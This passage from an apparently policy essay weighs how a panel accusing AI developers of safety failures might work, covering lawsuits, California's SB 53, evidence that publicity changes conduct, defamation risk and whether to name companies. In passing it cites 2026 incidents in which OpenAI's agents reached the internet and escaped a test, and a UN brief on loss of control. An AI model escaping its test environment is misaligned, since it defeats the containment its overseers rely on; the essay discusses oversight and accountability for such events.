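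A civil court can compel testimony and hear experts from both sides. It could also appoint a neutral expert, though judges seldom do. Its main drawback is that a complicated lawsuit can easily take more than two years. Most lawsuits also end in a settlement, often confidential, which would leave the panel's accusation undecided.

Lawsuits also discourage companies from sharing what they know. Sean McGregor founded the public AI Incident Database and wanted companies to contribute their own incidents. Eight years later few do, and in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames the fear that a plaintiff will obtain a detailed account of harm. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor argues that the first time something goes wrong should be an occasion to learn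 rather than to punish. The panel could follow this principle by mainly accusing companies that have ignored a warning or repeated a failure.

The gap is largest for failures that harm nobody outside the company. If OpenAI's agents had stopped after reaching the internet in May, there would have been no victim who could sue. NIST would have had the expertise to judge OpenAI's safeguards but no authority over the company.

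The panel could sometimes close this gap by accusing a developer of breaking its own safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If OpenAI had promised in its framework to stop a test after an escape, a court could decide whether it had done so. A case would be much harder to win if OpenAI had promised only "appropriate" monitoring, and hardest against a company that had promised nothing specific.

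If no adjudicator will act on an accusation, it only raises a question in public, with some supporting evidence. It may still prompt an answer, help a customer write a better contract, or show legislators what the law leaves out. These benefits are usually worth less than a decision, and the company remains under suspicion indefinitely. The panel should therefore accept a specific repair as a reason not to publish at all.

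Companies could also agree to a private adjudicator. American advertisers have had one since 1971, now called the National Advertising Division, which rules on competitors' complaints about each other's advertisements. It cannot fine anyone, but it can refer a case to the Federal Trade Commission if an advertiser refuses to take part or to follow a ruling. Its rules forbid the winner from using the ruling in advertising. AI companies could agree to something similar, with engineers among the judges, although its safety rulings would carry less weight if it had no regulator to refer cases to.

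### Does publicity change what companies do?

The best evidence comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers that broke safety rules, generally when the fine was above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared what happened after fines just above and just below the cutoff. Apart from the press release, these cases should have been alike in most respects.

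Johnson found that one press release reduced violations by 73 per cent at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Injuries fell too. He estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement in compliance. Employers seem to have feared their workers' reaction.

OSHA's press releases resemble accusations more than verdicts. The agency typically issues one when it proposes a fine, and the employer can still contest the case before an independent commission. But OSHA's inspectors have visited the workplace by then, and the employer knows that the commission will decide the case if it objects. We can therefore learn little from Johnson's results about accusations that nobody will judge.

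They are also hard to apply to a handful of frontier developers. Neighbouring employers may first learn of a factory's violation from a press release, whereas every AI company had heard of the Hugging Face break-in within days. The panel would add new information only if it uncovered something, such as an ignored alert. OSHA's effect came from many local employers, so nobody could test whether the panel's accusations worked by repeating Johnson's comparison on only six companies.

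Employees might be the best reason to expect an accusation to have some effect. Skilled AI researchers can change jobs easily, and many care about safety, so a developer could lose some of them if the accusation is credible. Customers put less pressure on a developer if their software already depends on its models.

Publicity can reduce violations even where customers cannot switch suppliers. From 1998 the United States required water utilities to report their violations to customers, and the larger ones had to mail the report to every household. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts and found that mailing the reports directly reduced violations by 30 to 44 per cent. Since households could not change supplier, the pressure presumably came from embarrassment and local politics.

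Other evidence has held up less well. Jin and Leslie (2003) credited hygiene grades in the windows of Los Angeles restaurants with a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the data and attributed the fall to the end of a salmonella outbreak. If recorded AI incidents declined after the panel's first accusation, the decline could also have other causes, such as better models or less reporting by companies.

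### Who can sue the panel?

A private panel could face a defamation suit every time it named a company. In the United States, a careful panel would probably win against a well-known developer, but defending the suit can be a heavy burden even for a panel that wins. In 1970 *Consumer Reports* wrote that the sound of instruments from a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room". Bose sued, arguing that the sound moved only along the wall between the speakers. The magazine's publisher won in the Supreme Court, but not until 1984.

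The notice to the company would help the panel show that it had been careful. But if OpenAI replied with a log disproving the accusation and the panel published anyway, OpenAI would have good evidence of recklessness. Phrasing the accusation as a question offers limited protection, because "OpenAI should explain why it ignored the alert" still implies that there was an alert and that OpenAI ignored it.

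An engineer named in the accusation would usually count as a private person and would have to prove only that the panel had been negligent, which is another reason to accuse only companies. The law can be harsher on publishers outside the United States. In England, a company must show serious financial loss, but if it does, the publisher generally has to prove that the statement was true or that publishing it was in the public interest.

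A private panel could avoid much of this liability by having developers consent in advance, in the contracts that give it access to their records. Consent is normally a complete defence as long as the panel follows the agreed procedure. The panel would still need insurance to cover accusations against companies that had not signed.

A federal panel would be much safer from defamation suits. The law that lets people sue the US government for its employees' wrongs excludes libel and slander, and officials have personal immunity for statements made as part of their duties. The Constitution offers the accused little protection either. In 1972 the police in Louisville, Kentucky, sent about 800 merchants a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included Edward Davis, a newspaper photographer who had been charged but not convicted. The charge was dropped soon afterwards. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976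 that damage to his reputation alone did not violate his right to due process.

However, immunity may come with stricter procedure. In 1960 the Supreme Court allowed the federal Civil Rights Commission to question Louisiana officials without telling them who had complained or letting them cross-examine witnesses, because the commission only gathered facts. Nine years later the Court considered a Louisiana commission that investigated crimes in labour relations and had to announce publicly whether it had found probable cause that named people had committed them. The leading opinion in *Jenkins v. McKeithen* held that people accused this way must be able to confront and cross-examine the witnesses against them.

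The AI panel would be closer to the second commission, since its purpose is to accuse in public. A court might not insist on cross-examination, because the panel would usually allege a broken safety duty rather than a crime, and the Louisville ruling may have weakened *Jenkins*. Congress should still provide for cross-examination when a case depends on a witness's word and no adjudicator will hear the case. It should also limit the immunity to honest mistakes. The company in the ASME boiler case lost its business because of a misleading letter, and victims of a panel member's deliberate lie should have someone to sue.

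### Naming the company

The panel could avoid some of these risks by leaving out names. But if it published, for example, that a frontier developer had resumed a dangerous test after its agents escaped, readers would probably work out which developer it meant, as Judge Schweitzer feared would happen in the quiz show case.

Suppose only one of six frontier developers resumed its test, and the panel reports this without naming the company. A reader who knows nothing else would give each developer a one in six chance of being responsible, so the five innocent companies would also be under suspicion and have good reason to deny responsibility. After five believable denials, everyone would know which company the panel meant, without that company ever having had a named accusation to answer.

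Leaving out the developer's name works better while the panel is still asking questions. When the Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not specify which developers had received requests for information, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests were not accusations, and several companies were receiving them. In October, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had become public, Virkkunen named both companies, as Bot Mutiny recounts.

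By then another official body had gone further. On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published a brief that named OpenAI and Hugging Face. Leaving out the names would not have hidden who was involved, since OpenAI had admitted its role two months earlier. But the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), also gives as the "default interpretation" that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. This interpretation criticises somebody's conduct, and the panel had no adjudicator to send it to, so a reader could easily take it as a verdict on OpenAI.

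Anonymous publication makes most sense for a failure that most developers share. If five of the six had tests that could reach the internet by accident, the panel could publish that number and describe the repair. The sixth company might complain, but it could show its safeguards, and the others would have an incentive to fix theirs before anyone asked about them. The panel should leave out dates, software names and anything else that could identify one company's incident.

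If only one or two companies have failed, the panel should name them once it has enough evidence to accuse them, and otherwise keep the matter private.
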